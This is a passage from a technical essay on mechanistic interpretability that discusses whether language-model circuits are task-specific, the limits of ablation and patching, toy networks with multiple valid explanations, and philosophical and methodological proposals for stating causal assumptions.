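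In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits share 17 components, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. Li and Subramani recorded where the three heads attend from the end of the prompt, using 16 prompts per task.

| Head | Attention to the start-of-text marker | Attention to the body of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 10 | 76% | 10% |
| Layer 9, head 21 | 42% | 39% |
| Layer 15, head 18 | 14% | 74% |

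The head in layer 4 uses the start of the text as an attention sink. The head in layer 9 divides its attention, and in the multiple-choice tasks it attends to the answer labels. The head in layer 15 attends to whatever the task is about: the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in the indirect object task.

This last head may drive several tasks. If it copies what it attends to, as the name movers in GPT-2 small do, it would output a number in one task and a name in another, and would help determine the answer in both. It would then be a driver despite its low task specificity. Attention patterns can't confirm this, though, because they don't show what the head writes or whether later layers use that output.

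### Why removing whole blocks cannot settle the matter

Li and Subramani suggest that the shared MLP blocks do general work such as storing knowledge, converting tokens into a useful form or adjusting information about position. Some of these jobs would make the blocks drivers, and others would make them enablers. Zero ablation can't distinguish these possibilities. If three hypothetical blocks each did a different one of these jobs, and each was essential to both addition and the indirect object task, zeroing any of them would disrupt both tasks.

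| What the block provides | Zero the block | Set the block to its average | Patch in the block from another sum | Zero only the neurons that addition needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant level that later layers need | Both tasks fail | No effect | No effect | Both tasks fail |
| A number or a name, carried by the same neurons | Both tasks fail | Both tasks fail | The model answers the other sum | Both tasks fail |
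| Numbers and names, carried by separate neurons | Both tasks fail | Both tasks fail | The model answers the other sum | Only addition fails |

The first block is an enabler, and the other two drive both tasks. Zeroing a whole block gives the same result for all three.

The first possibility is a concern in these models because early MLP blocks often create massive activations, and Llama-3.2-3B is one of the models that can't work without them. Zeroing an early block could therefore ruin performance on all six tasks for a reason unrelated to sums or names.

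Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation, averaging each component over corrupted prompts from the same task. They averaged each prompt position separately, which should largely preserve a massive activation at the first token. The results barely changed. For heads and blocks under EAP-IG, average necessity rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and the average specificity gap rose from 0.7 to 1.6 points. For neurons, the gap rose from 29.4 to 36.1 points. Accuracy losses under the two kinds of ablation correlated at 0.97 for heads and blocks.

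Mean ablation removes only what varies, so the circuits must contain something that varies with the prompt and that the model needs. The damage therefore does not come mainly from losing a constant level. But Li and Subramani removed each circuit as a whole, so some of its blocks could still be enablers. Their ablation also removed information about grammar and wording, not just the content of the answer, because they averaged over differently worded science questions, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged within each template.

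The results for neurons suggest that the third row of the table is at least partly right, because individual neurons in the MLP blocks are much more specific than the blocks themselves. A single block may therefore contain both drivers and enablers, so that neither label fits the whole block. To test this, researchers could patch one shared block at a time between two prompts of the same task, check whether the answer changes to match the prompt the patch came from, and then repeat the test with groups of neurons.

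### Why the neurons that determine an answer may not recur

Some drivers should have low reuse, so low reuse isn't necessarily a defect in a circuit. Suppose a model represents each name with a different neuron, and the prompts use 100 names equally often, two at a time. The neuron for "Mary" can determine the answer only when Mary is mentioned, which happens in 2% of prompts, so it will never reach the 50% threshold. A neuron that responds to wording shared by all the prompts could reach it easily. Keeping only the components that most prompts have in common can therefore discard the drivers and retain components that respond to the template.

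Something similar seems to happen in the indirect object task, where removing the neuron circuit left the models' accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani then studied Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations using many learned features, few of which are active at once. Removing the 256 features that most indirect object prompts had in common left accuracy at 100%. When they instead removed the most important features for each prompt, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features encode the template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

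The comparison is uneven because the researchers removed over a thousand features for each individual prompt, choosing them for their effect on that prompt. It still shows that a circuit can be consistent without containing the components that determine the answer.

Across all six tasks in this model, circuits of features behaved much like circuits of neurons. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with at least 91% on every task for heads and blocks. The biggest difference in reuse was in addition, where 41% of a prompt's features recurred but only 4% of its neurons. When Li and Subramani used four times as many features on three of the tasks, reuse did not increase. The specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits were smaller, with an average of 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons.

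### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even a large specificity gap doesn't show that a circuit has a task-specific function. The best demonstration is in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the processor in an early Atari games console, a machine that engineers understand completely. Jonas and Kording removed each of the processor's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, would still start.

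Removing 1,565 of the transistors had no effect, and removing another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each stopped one or two of the games when removed. By the logic of an ablation experiment, a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong is uniquely necessary for that game. Its specificity gap would be as large as possible, because removing it stops Donkey Kong completely without affecting the other games.

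But a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong does not have the function of running Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording point out that transistors implement simple operations, such as part of an adder, and that the result is unlikely to generalise to other games. The other two games may not need that transistor's operation while they start up. With more games, many of the apparently specific transistors would presumably turn out to matter for several.

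The same reasoning applies to the neuron circuits. Addition is the only arithmetic task of the six, so neurons that process numbers in general could look specific to addition even if the model also needs them for dates and prices. Neuron circuits for most pairs of tasks barely overlap, but those for the two closest tasks, both sets of science questions, overlap by 0.35 to 0.56, depending on the model. If Li and Subramani had included only tasks as similar as these, the neuron circuits would probably have looked much less specific.

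The transistors whose removal stops every game are no easier to interpret. Some may keep the processor's clock running and others may hold the data the processor is using, and removing either kind prevents the games from starting. Jonas and Kording think ablation would be more informative if the processor repeated a single operation, letting researchers isolate one function. Prompts that differ in only one respect serve a similar purpose in language models.

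### Heads that do the same job in two tasks

Two tasks can share a component because it does the same job in both. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such cases in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. They compared the indirect object task with one in which the model has to name an object's colour, such as the pencil's when the prompt mentions a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter.

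The circuits for the indirect object task and the colour task had 25 of 32 attention heads in common, or 78%. In both, some heads detect a repeated word and others, the movers, copy a word to the output. The main difference is in which heads direct the movers' attention. Inhibition heads steer it away from one of the names in the indirect object task, while other heads steer it towards the object the question is about in the colour task. Blocking those other heads from attending to the question lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, close to the result of guessing among the three colours.

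Li and Subramani object that such overlap doesn't establish a shared algorithm, since the shared components might be necessary for every task. The objection has some force against the 78% figure, although MLP blocks can't have inflated it, because Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads. They also mention that in GPT-2 small, the circuit another group found for comparing years shares almost nothing with the indirect object circuit.

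A second experiment provides better evidence. GPT-2 Medium always answered the colour questions with one of the three colours in the prompt, but was right only about half the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%. The mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the earlier work on indirect objects predicted.

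This result is about the effects of the heads' states, which ablation doesn't show. The same inhibition heads turn the mover heads away from a repeated name in one task and from a wrong colour in the other. But the researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the inhibition heads should attend. These heads can drive the answer in the colour task, but in the unmodified model they slightly hindered performance.

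### Stability within a task and during training

Circuits can also change between versions of the same task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gives every connection *e* in a model a score instead of deciding which ones belong to the circuit:

c(*e*) = average change in the performance measure when *e* is ablated

Sun then compares the scores for two subtasks by their rank correlation, which is 1 if the connections come in the same order of importance. *Circuit stability* is the average correlation over pairs of subtasks. If the task can be divided in several ways, Sun uses the lowest average. This measure is related to stability in the philosophical sense but differs from it, because it measures whether the same connections matter in each subtask, and a connection could keep its rank while its effect on the answer changed.

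Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. In Gemma 2 2B, all the subtasks formed a single group when the required correlation was 0.4, suggesting that some connections matter for addition generally. At 0.6, they split into about five groups. Sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the answer. The model's accuracy also differed with the order, in some cases by more than 20%. Sun presents this correlation only as a sign of a possible causal link.

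A claim about a circuit should depend on background conditions when the correct computation does, so greater stability is not always better. In expressions whose only operator is "not", brackets never change the truth value. Yet when Sun added brackets to such expressions, the small model phi-1.5 relied on different connections and its accuracy fell by 40%. If an expression also contains "and", brackets can change its meaning. The model's connections differed there too, as they should, and its accuracy held up.

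A list of important components can also change while the computation stays the same. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights through training on 300 billion tokens. The heads that performed a given step of the indirect object task sometimes changed during training, but the overall procedure stayed the same.

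Li and Subramani found less consistency when they compared prompts at different stages of OLMo-2-1B's training. With a strict threshold of 95%, reuse of heads and blocks was between 44% and 67% early in training but later fell to 26% or less on every task, until a final phase with different training data. Tigges and colleagues studied which procedure the model follows, while reuse measures whether the same components are important for different prompts. The two findings are compatible because a procedure can survive even if different heads carry it out.

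### Heads whose role depends on other heads

All these comparisons assume that a component has one role in a given task. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) provide evidence against this in *Causal Head Gating*. They multiply each attention head's output by a gate, a number between 0 (which removes the head) and 1 (which leaves it unchanged). They keep the model's weights fixed and adjust all the gates together to make the correct text as probable as possible.

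The gate of a head that makes no difference could end up anywhere, so Nam and colleagues fit the gates twice, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0:

- If a gate stays near 1 in both cases, the head is *facilitating*.
- If it stays near 0 in both cases, the head is *interfering*.
- If it follows the pressure, the head is *irrelevant*.

They repeated this ten times, with different random seeds, for each of four Llama 3 models and three kinds of task. The table shows how often heads in Llama-3.2-3B were facilitating.

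| Task | Heads that were facilitating in every run | Heads that were facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.5% | 67.9% |
| Common sense | 4.5% | 75.4% |
| Mathematics | 24.6% | 75.1% |

Nam and colleagues infer that a model contains several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task and have little overlap. Whether a head matters then depends on which other heads are active.

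The formula *y* = *g* AND (*a* OR *b*), in which *g* is an enabler and *a* and *b* are redundant drivers, would produce the same pattern. Under pressure towards 0, the procedure has to keep *g* but needs only one of *a* and *b*, and the choice between them may be random. *g* would then be facilitating in every run, and *a* and *b* would each be facilitating in only some. A researcher who kept only the components that were facilitating in every run would keep the enabler and discard both drivers. The few heads that facilitated syntax in every run could therefore be enablers, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because a driver without a substitute would also be facilitating in every run.

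At least some facilitating heads are probably drivers. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Nam and colleagues used the patching methods of Todd and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues to find heads whose activations can supply a task or a rule. The highest facilitation scores of these heads over all the runs were higher than those of the other heads.

Nam and colleagues also changed the procedure to search directly for specificity. They fitted gates meant to preserve a model's accuracy when the prompt gave instructions and destroy it when the prompt gave only worked examples, or the reverse. They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. In one test, the sixth task was forming plurals, and the gates were meant to preserve accuracy with examples. That accuracy fell only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%. The reverse was less successful, because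 the gates reduced accuracy with examples to 0% but also reduced accuracy with instructions to 21%.

Heads can therefore be fairly specific to one way of presenting a task if researchers select them for that, whereas Li and Subramani selected components only for their importance. But this specificity doesn't show that a head drives the behaviour, because the Donkey Kong transistor would pass the same kind of test. The heads that the gates suppress may carry the task that the examples define, or may only help the model read a list of examples.

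## Small networks with several correct explanations

Nam and colleagues inferred that a model contains several sets of heads that can each perform a task on their own. If several explanations of a model pass the same test, a researcher can't use that test to determine which components drive the answer. The reasons for this are hard to see in a network with billions of weights, but anyone can check a very small network by hand.

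### Two inputs that are always equal

Suppose a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1. One hidden unit copies the first input and another copies the second. The output copies the first hidden unit, so the second input has no influence on the output. Suppose also that the two inputs are always equal, so the network only receives (0, 0) or (1, 1).

A researcher proposes a wrong explanation, in which the second input sets the first hidden unit and this unit sets the output. One way to test it comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) generalised as a foundation for interpretability. In a simple form of the test, the researcher matches each step of the explanation with a part of the network, intervenes on the same step in both, and checks whether the two still agree. The only intermediate step is the first hidden unit. The researcher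 can leave it alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1 for each of the two inputs, which gives six tests, and the wrong explanation passes all of them.

The explanation fails when the two inputs differ. For (1, 0) it predicts 0, but the network outputs 1, and for (0, 1) it predicts 1, but the network outputs 0.

Activation patching would not catch the mistake. Patching the first hidden unit from one run into the other changes the output, while patching the second changes nothing. This shows that the first unit drives the output, which the wrong explanation already gets right, but it doesn't show which input that unit reads. In a network this small, inspecting the weights would identify the input, but this is seldom practical in a language model.

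Prompts can have the same defect. Suppose a researcher writes every question about France in French and every question about Italy in Italian. The model may answer "Paris" because the question is about France, or only because it is in French. If patching a head changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that head could be carrying either the country or the language. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't show which, but a question about France written in Italian would help separate the two.

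The wrong explanation names the second input, which does nothing, so changing that input alone would not change the output. Restricting the explanation to equal inputs, where all its predictions are right, is sensible but doesn't fix this error.

Untested inputs pose a more general problem, which every science shares. For any finite set of tests, one can build a second network that agrees with the first on all of them but differs on some other input. The equal inputs are a worse problem, because the explanation is wrong about how the network handles inputs that were in the test.

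### One function, two circuits

Allowing every possible input doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. The next network, also invented, outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has four hidden units:

| Inputs | Either | Both | First only | Second only | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

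The output is 1 whenever this score is positive:

score = either − both + first only + second only − 0.5

A circuit here is any set of hidden units that gives the right output for all four inputs when the other units are set to zero. The four hidden units form 16 sets, six of which are circuits. Two of the six are minimal, meaning that they fail if any unit is removed. They share no units. One consists of "either" and "both", and computes "at least one input, but not both". The other consists of "first only" and "second only", and detects each of the two acceptable cases separately.

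Removing "both" is the only single ablation that changes any of the full network's answers. Without it, nothing cancels "either" when the inputs are (1, 1), so the network wrongly outputs 1. A researcher using single ablations would therefore conclude that "both" is the essential unit, although one of the two minimal circuits doesn't contain it.

A researcher who has chosen a circuit may still have several ways to describe it. In the first pair, the output could be 1 when "either" is on and "both" is off, or when exactly one of the two units is on. These descriptions agree for all four inputs and differ only when "both" is on and "either" is off, a state that no input produces. A researcher can create this state by patching "either" from the run on (0, 0) and "both" from the run on (1, 1). The circuit then outputs 0, so the first description is right. This intervention would fail the condition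 adapted from Weber, that some ordinary input should produce the new state. Restricting interventions to normal states is useful for measuring specificity, but it can rule out the only experiment that distinguishes two explanations.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider circuits to be generally non-unique, because other circuits can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Knowing about either pair of units is enough to predict the small network's outputs, but a researcher who wants to predict what happens when one pair is disabled has to know about both, because the remaining pair still gives every answer correctly.

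Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about language models. Steering a model towards some behaviour may require finding only a group of related dimensions, whereas editing a piece of knowledge requires finding the individual ones. Nanda and colleagues take the pragmatic view that researchers should judge their methods by success on well-chosen practical tasks, not by internal measures. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practice task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the practice task but fail at the real goal. That seems right for the small network, because someone who practised only on cases where one pair was already disabled would be badly prepared for the intact network.

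Calling a component *a* driver requires less than calling a circuit *the* mechanism. In the run on (0, 0), patching in the value of either unit, "either" or "first only", from the run on (1, 0) changes the output to 1. Both units are therefore drivers in this comparison. The second driver doesn't refute the claim about the first, but it means that controlling only one of them won't always control the output.

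### Whether picking a cause reflects our interests

A stronger, philosophical objection is that there is no fact about which factor is the real cause. On this view, everything that an effect depends on is equally a cause, and singling out one factor reflects people's interests. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, call this the "egalitarian" concept of causation. In their example, someone causes an email to be sent by pressing "send", but the flow of electricity to the laptop is just as much a cause. Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and the philosopher David Lewis dismissed the usual ways of choosing among them as "invidious discrimination".

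Hart and Honoré thought that the line courts draw between causes and "mere conditions" is often a matter of fact, not legal policy, as Lipton explains in *Causation Outside the Law*. They found two main principles behind it, choice and abnormality, and Summers argues in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that experiments in psychology support both. But abnormality is an awkward basis for a fact about a machine, because "normal" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen.

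Hitchcock and Knobe (*Cause and Norm*, 2009) think people combine the two meanings. They describe an experiment about a receptionist who keeps pens that administrative assistants may take and professors may not, though both groups take them. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and the receptionist later has none left to write down an important message. People rated how far they agreed that each person caused the problem, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant.

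The problem depended on both people in the same way, so the difference can't come from the causal structure. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that people imagine the abnormal event replaced by a more normal one and ask whether the outcome would have changed. They consider this habit useful because the causal structure includes everything someone could change to prevent the problem, and judging the cause this way picks out what they should change.

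Stability and specificity also wouldn't separate the professor from the assistant if both took pens equally often, so the two criteria don't capture everything people mean by "the cause". If a network needed two components in exactly the same way, and both varied across the prompts, both would count as drivers, however odd one seemed to the researcher.

Frequency also affects people's choices, and here their judgments follow a rule. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, discusses a measure that Icard and colleagues proposed in 2017:

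strength = P(cause absent) × necessity + P(cause present) × sufficiency

Necessity is the probability that removing a cause would prevent the effect, and sufficiency is the probability that introducing it would produce the effect. Suppose a fire needs both lightning, which is present 10% of the time, and dry leaves, which are present 90% of the time. Removing either would prevent the fire, so each has a necessity of 1. Lightning has a sufficiency of 0.9 because it starts a fire only when there are dry leaves. Dry leaves have a sufficiency of 0.1 because they catch fire only when there is lightning.

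- For lightning, the strength is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.
- For dry leaves, it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

People do tend to choose the rarer factor in such cases. When either factor would have been enough, they tend to choose the more common one, and the measure predicts this too. For a gate that is open on 90% of prompts and a head that is active on 10%, the measure would pick the head. Swapping the two frequencies would reverse the choice, even if the network worked the same way.

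Woodward's reply to the objection is that different causal judgments answer different questions. Which question we ask depends on our interests, but once we have specified it, whether an answer is correct can be, and often is, objective. He also gives an example of a causal fact that doesn't depend on frequency. If a poison usually kills whoever swallows it, this remains true however rarely people swallow it. His article sets aside scientific uses of causal selection, so applying his reply to neural networks extends it.

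The extension seems reasonable. The researcher chooses the prompts, the interventions and the output measure. After that, the effect of a patch is a fact about the network, and another researcher could measure it and get the same number. The same holds for SPEC once someone has chosen the distribution it depends on.

### A head that varies only in some comparisons

A component whose status changes with the prompts is a harder case for this reply. Suppose, again with invented components, that one head carries the country in a question and another carries the question's language. Together they select one of eight answers, the capitals of Britain, France, Germany and Italy in English ("London", "Paris", "Berlin", "Rome") or Italian ("Londra", "Parigi", "Berlino", "Roma"). The table shows how many bits of control each head has over the answer when all the prompts in a set are equally likely,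 and includes a constant gate for comparison.

| Prompts compared | Country head | Language head | Constant gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four countries, in English only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Italy only, in both languages | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Four countries, in both languages | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who used only English prompts would see no difference between the language head and the gate. Both would have a patch score of 0, and zeroing either might break the answer, so both would count as enablers by the usual tests. A researcher who used only questions about Italy would call the language head a driver and the country head a background condition.

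The two researchers don't contradict each other, because every number in the table describes the same network and none depends on anyone's sense of what is normal. So the reply holds, but only if researchers state the comparison along with the result. "The language head is an enabler" is incomplete without a comparison, just as "Milan is to the north" is incomplete without a place that it is north of.

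The gate scores 0 in every set of prompts, while the language head scores 0 only where the researcher has held the language fixed. A zero from one set is therefore weak grounds for calling a component an enabler. The evidence about massive activations is better, because they stayed nearly constant over 100 varied texts. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Here, a prompt in Italian reveals the difference between the gate and the language head. Varied prompts therefore help, but reporting only an average over all of them can hide a driver, as it hid the radio's selector.

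### Proposals to state the assumptions

In 2026, two position papers asked researchers to make such conditions explicit. Joshi and colleagues want a causal claim to specify three things:

- The *estimand* is the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as the average change in the logit difference when a head takes its activation from another prompt.
- The *intervention class* is the set of changes the researcher allows, such as patches from English prompts about other countries.
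- The *equivalence class* is the set of explanations that the evidence can't distinguish.

For the network with two equal inputs, the equivalence class would contain both "the output follows the first input" and "the output follows the second input". Listing both would show that the experiment hadn't determined which is true.

Joshi and colleagues also tested how well the language of published papers matches their evidence, in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. They coded the claims using Judea Pearl's three levels of causal claim, which are, from lowest to highest: correlations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case under a different intervention. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. For example, papers described the results of activation patching with words such as "encodes" or "the circuit".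 The coding depends on how one reads ordinary verbs, and Joshi and colleagues accept that some of these verbs may only be conventions of the field.

They place necessity at the highest level because it concerns whether the output would have been different without a component on a specific input. They say patching doesn't establish this, which is true, but it seems easier to establish for a neural network than for a patient in a medical trial. With random sampling switched off, a network gives the same output every time it receives the same prompt, so a researcher can set the component to zero, run the prompt again and compare the outputs. It is much harder to show that no other component could have played the same role.

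Lin and Liu (2026) borrow a convention from econometrics in another paper titled *Position*. Under this convention, researchers who make a causal claim should say in the abstract that it is causal and name the strategy that supports it. They should also list their assumptions in a numbered section, test them or say what would count against them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't work through a dormant pathway.

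To show the need for this, Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers, with one person doing the coding:

| Finding | Papers (of 10) |
|---|---|
| A section devoted to the assumptions | 0 |
| Some discussion of the assumptions | 6 |
| No explicit statement of them | 4 |
| A test that could have refuted an assumption | 0 |
| A measure such as faithfulness offered as causal support, without stating assumptions | 5 |

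On the last point, three more papers did so in part. Lin and Liu chose the sample deliberately, so the counts don't show how common these practices are. Some of the coding seems severe. They record no refuting test in Wang and colleagues' study of the indirect object circuit, but Wang and colleagues did test whether the circuit was complete, and reported that in the worst cases it was not. Lin and Liu also fault that study for not engaging with an objection that Makelov and colleagues published a year later.

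A second audit, in which two coders reviewed 30 papers, also found no section on assumptions. However, the coders read only the abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they were unlikely to find one. They often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions, with agreement only modestly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement). Of the 30 papers, 19 offered a measure of success in place of assumptions by the coders' stricter rule, and 26 did by the looser rule.

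The case for disclosure doesn't depend much on these counts. Several disputes about the circuits and edits described earlier arose because a measurement relied on an unstated condition, such as which ablation the researchers used or whether a subspace was active in normal operation. Lin and Liu acknowledge that a list of assumptions can become a formality. Such a list would be more useful if it named the comparison set and at least one kind of prompt on which the claim might fail.

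### Choosing the variables

No list of assumptions removes the need to decide what the variables are. Someone has to do this before any causal analysis can begin, and the analysis can't show that the choice was right. Consider the radio with eight stations, switched on half the time. The scores in bits depend on what counts as the effect:

| Effect | Dial | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Which station plays, or silence | 1.5 | 1 |
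| Sound or silence | 0 | 1 |
| The news, or anything else (including silence) | 0.21 | 0.07 |

If the effect is described as sound or silence, the switch has all the control and the dial has none. All three rows have the same radio, used the same way, and differ only in how the effect is described.

Everyone can agree on which description applies to a radio, but it is harder to agree on a claim such as "this head makes the model truthful". One researcher might count a model as truthful if its answers are correct, and another if it admits when it doesn't know. A head could control whether the model admits ignorance without affecting whether its answers are correct. Researchers must also judge whether an answer fits either definition, and whether the experiment changed truthfulness or something that usually goes with it, such as caution. On one view, this makes every causal variable a subjective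 choice, so researchers should define each variable in plain words, check by hand that a sample of the labels fits the definition, and publish the procedure so that others can dispute it.

An algorithm that chooses the variables still relies on assumptions chosen by the researcher. A sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that few features are active at once. Searches for a match between a network and a simple algorithm also depend on which matching functions the researcher allows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that a matching function of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm, so a match found this way is no evidence that the network uses that algorithm. Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear functions, but that assumes networks represent information linearly.

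Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how faithfully an explanation fits a model is well defined. This is compatible, up to a point, with a subjective choice of variables. People choose the terms of an explanation, but interventions on the network can still show that the explanation is false. The choice causes little trouble when the effect is whether a model prefers "Paris" to "Rome", because the two tokens fix the variable and nobody has to interpret the output. It causes much more when the effect is honesty or caution, because two researchers could run the same patch on the same head and disagree about whether the behaviour had changed.
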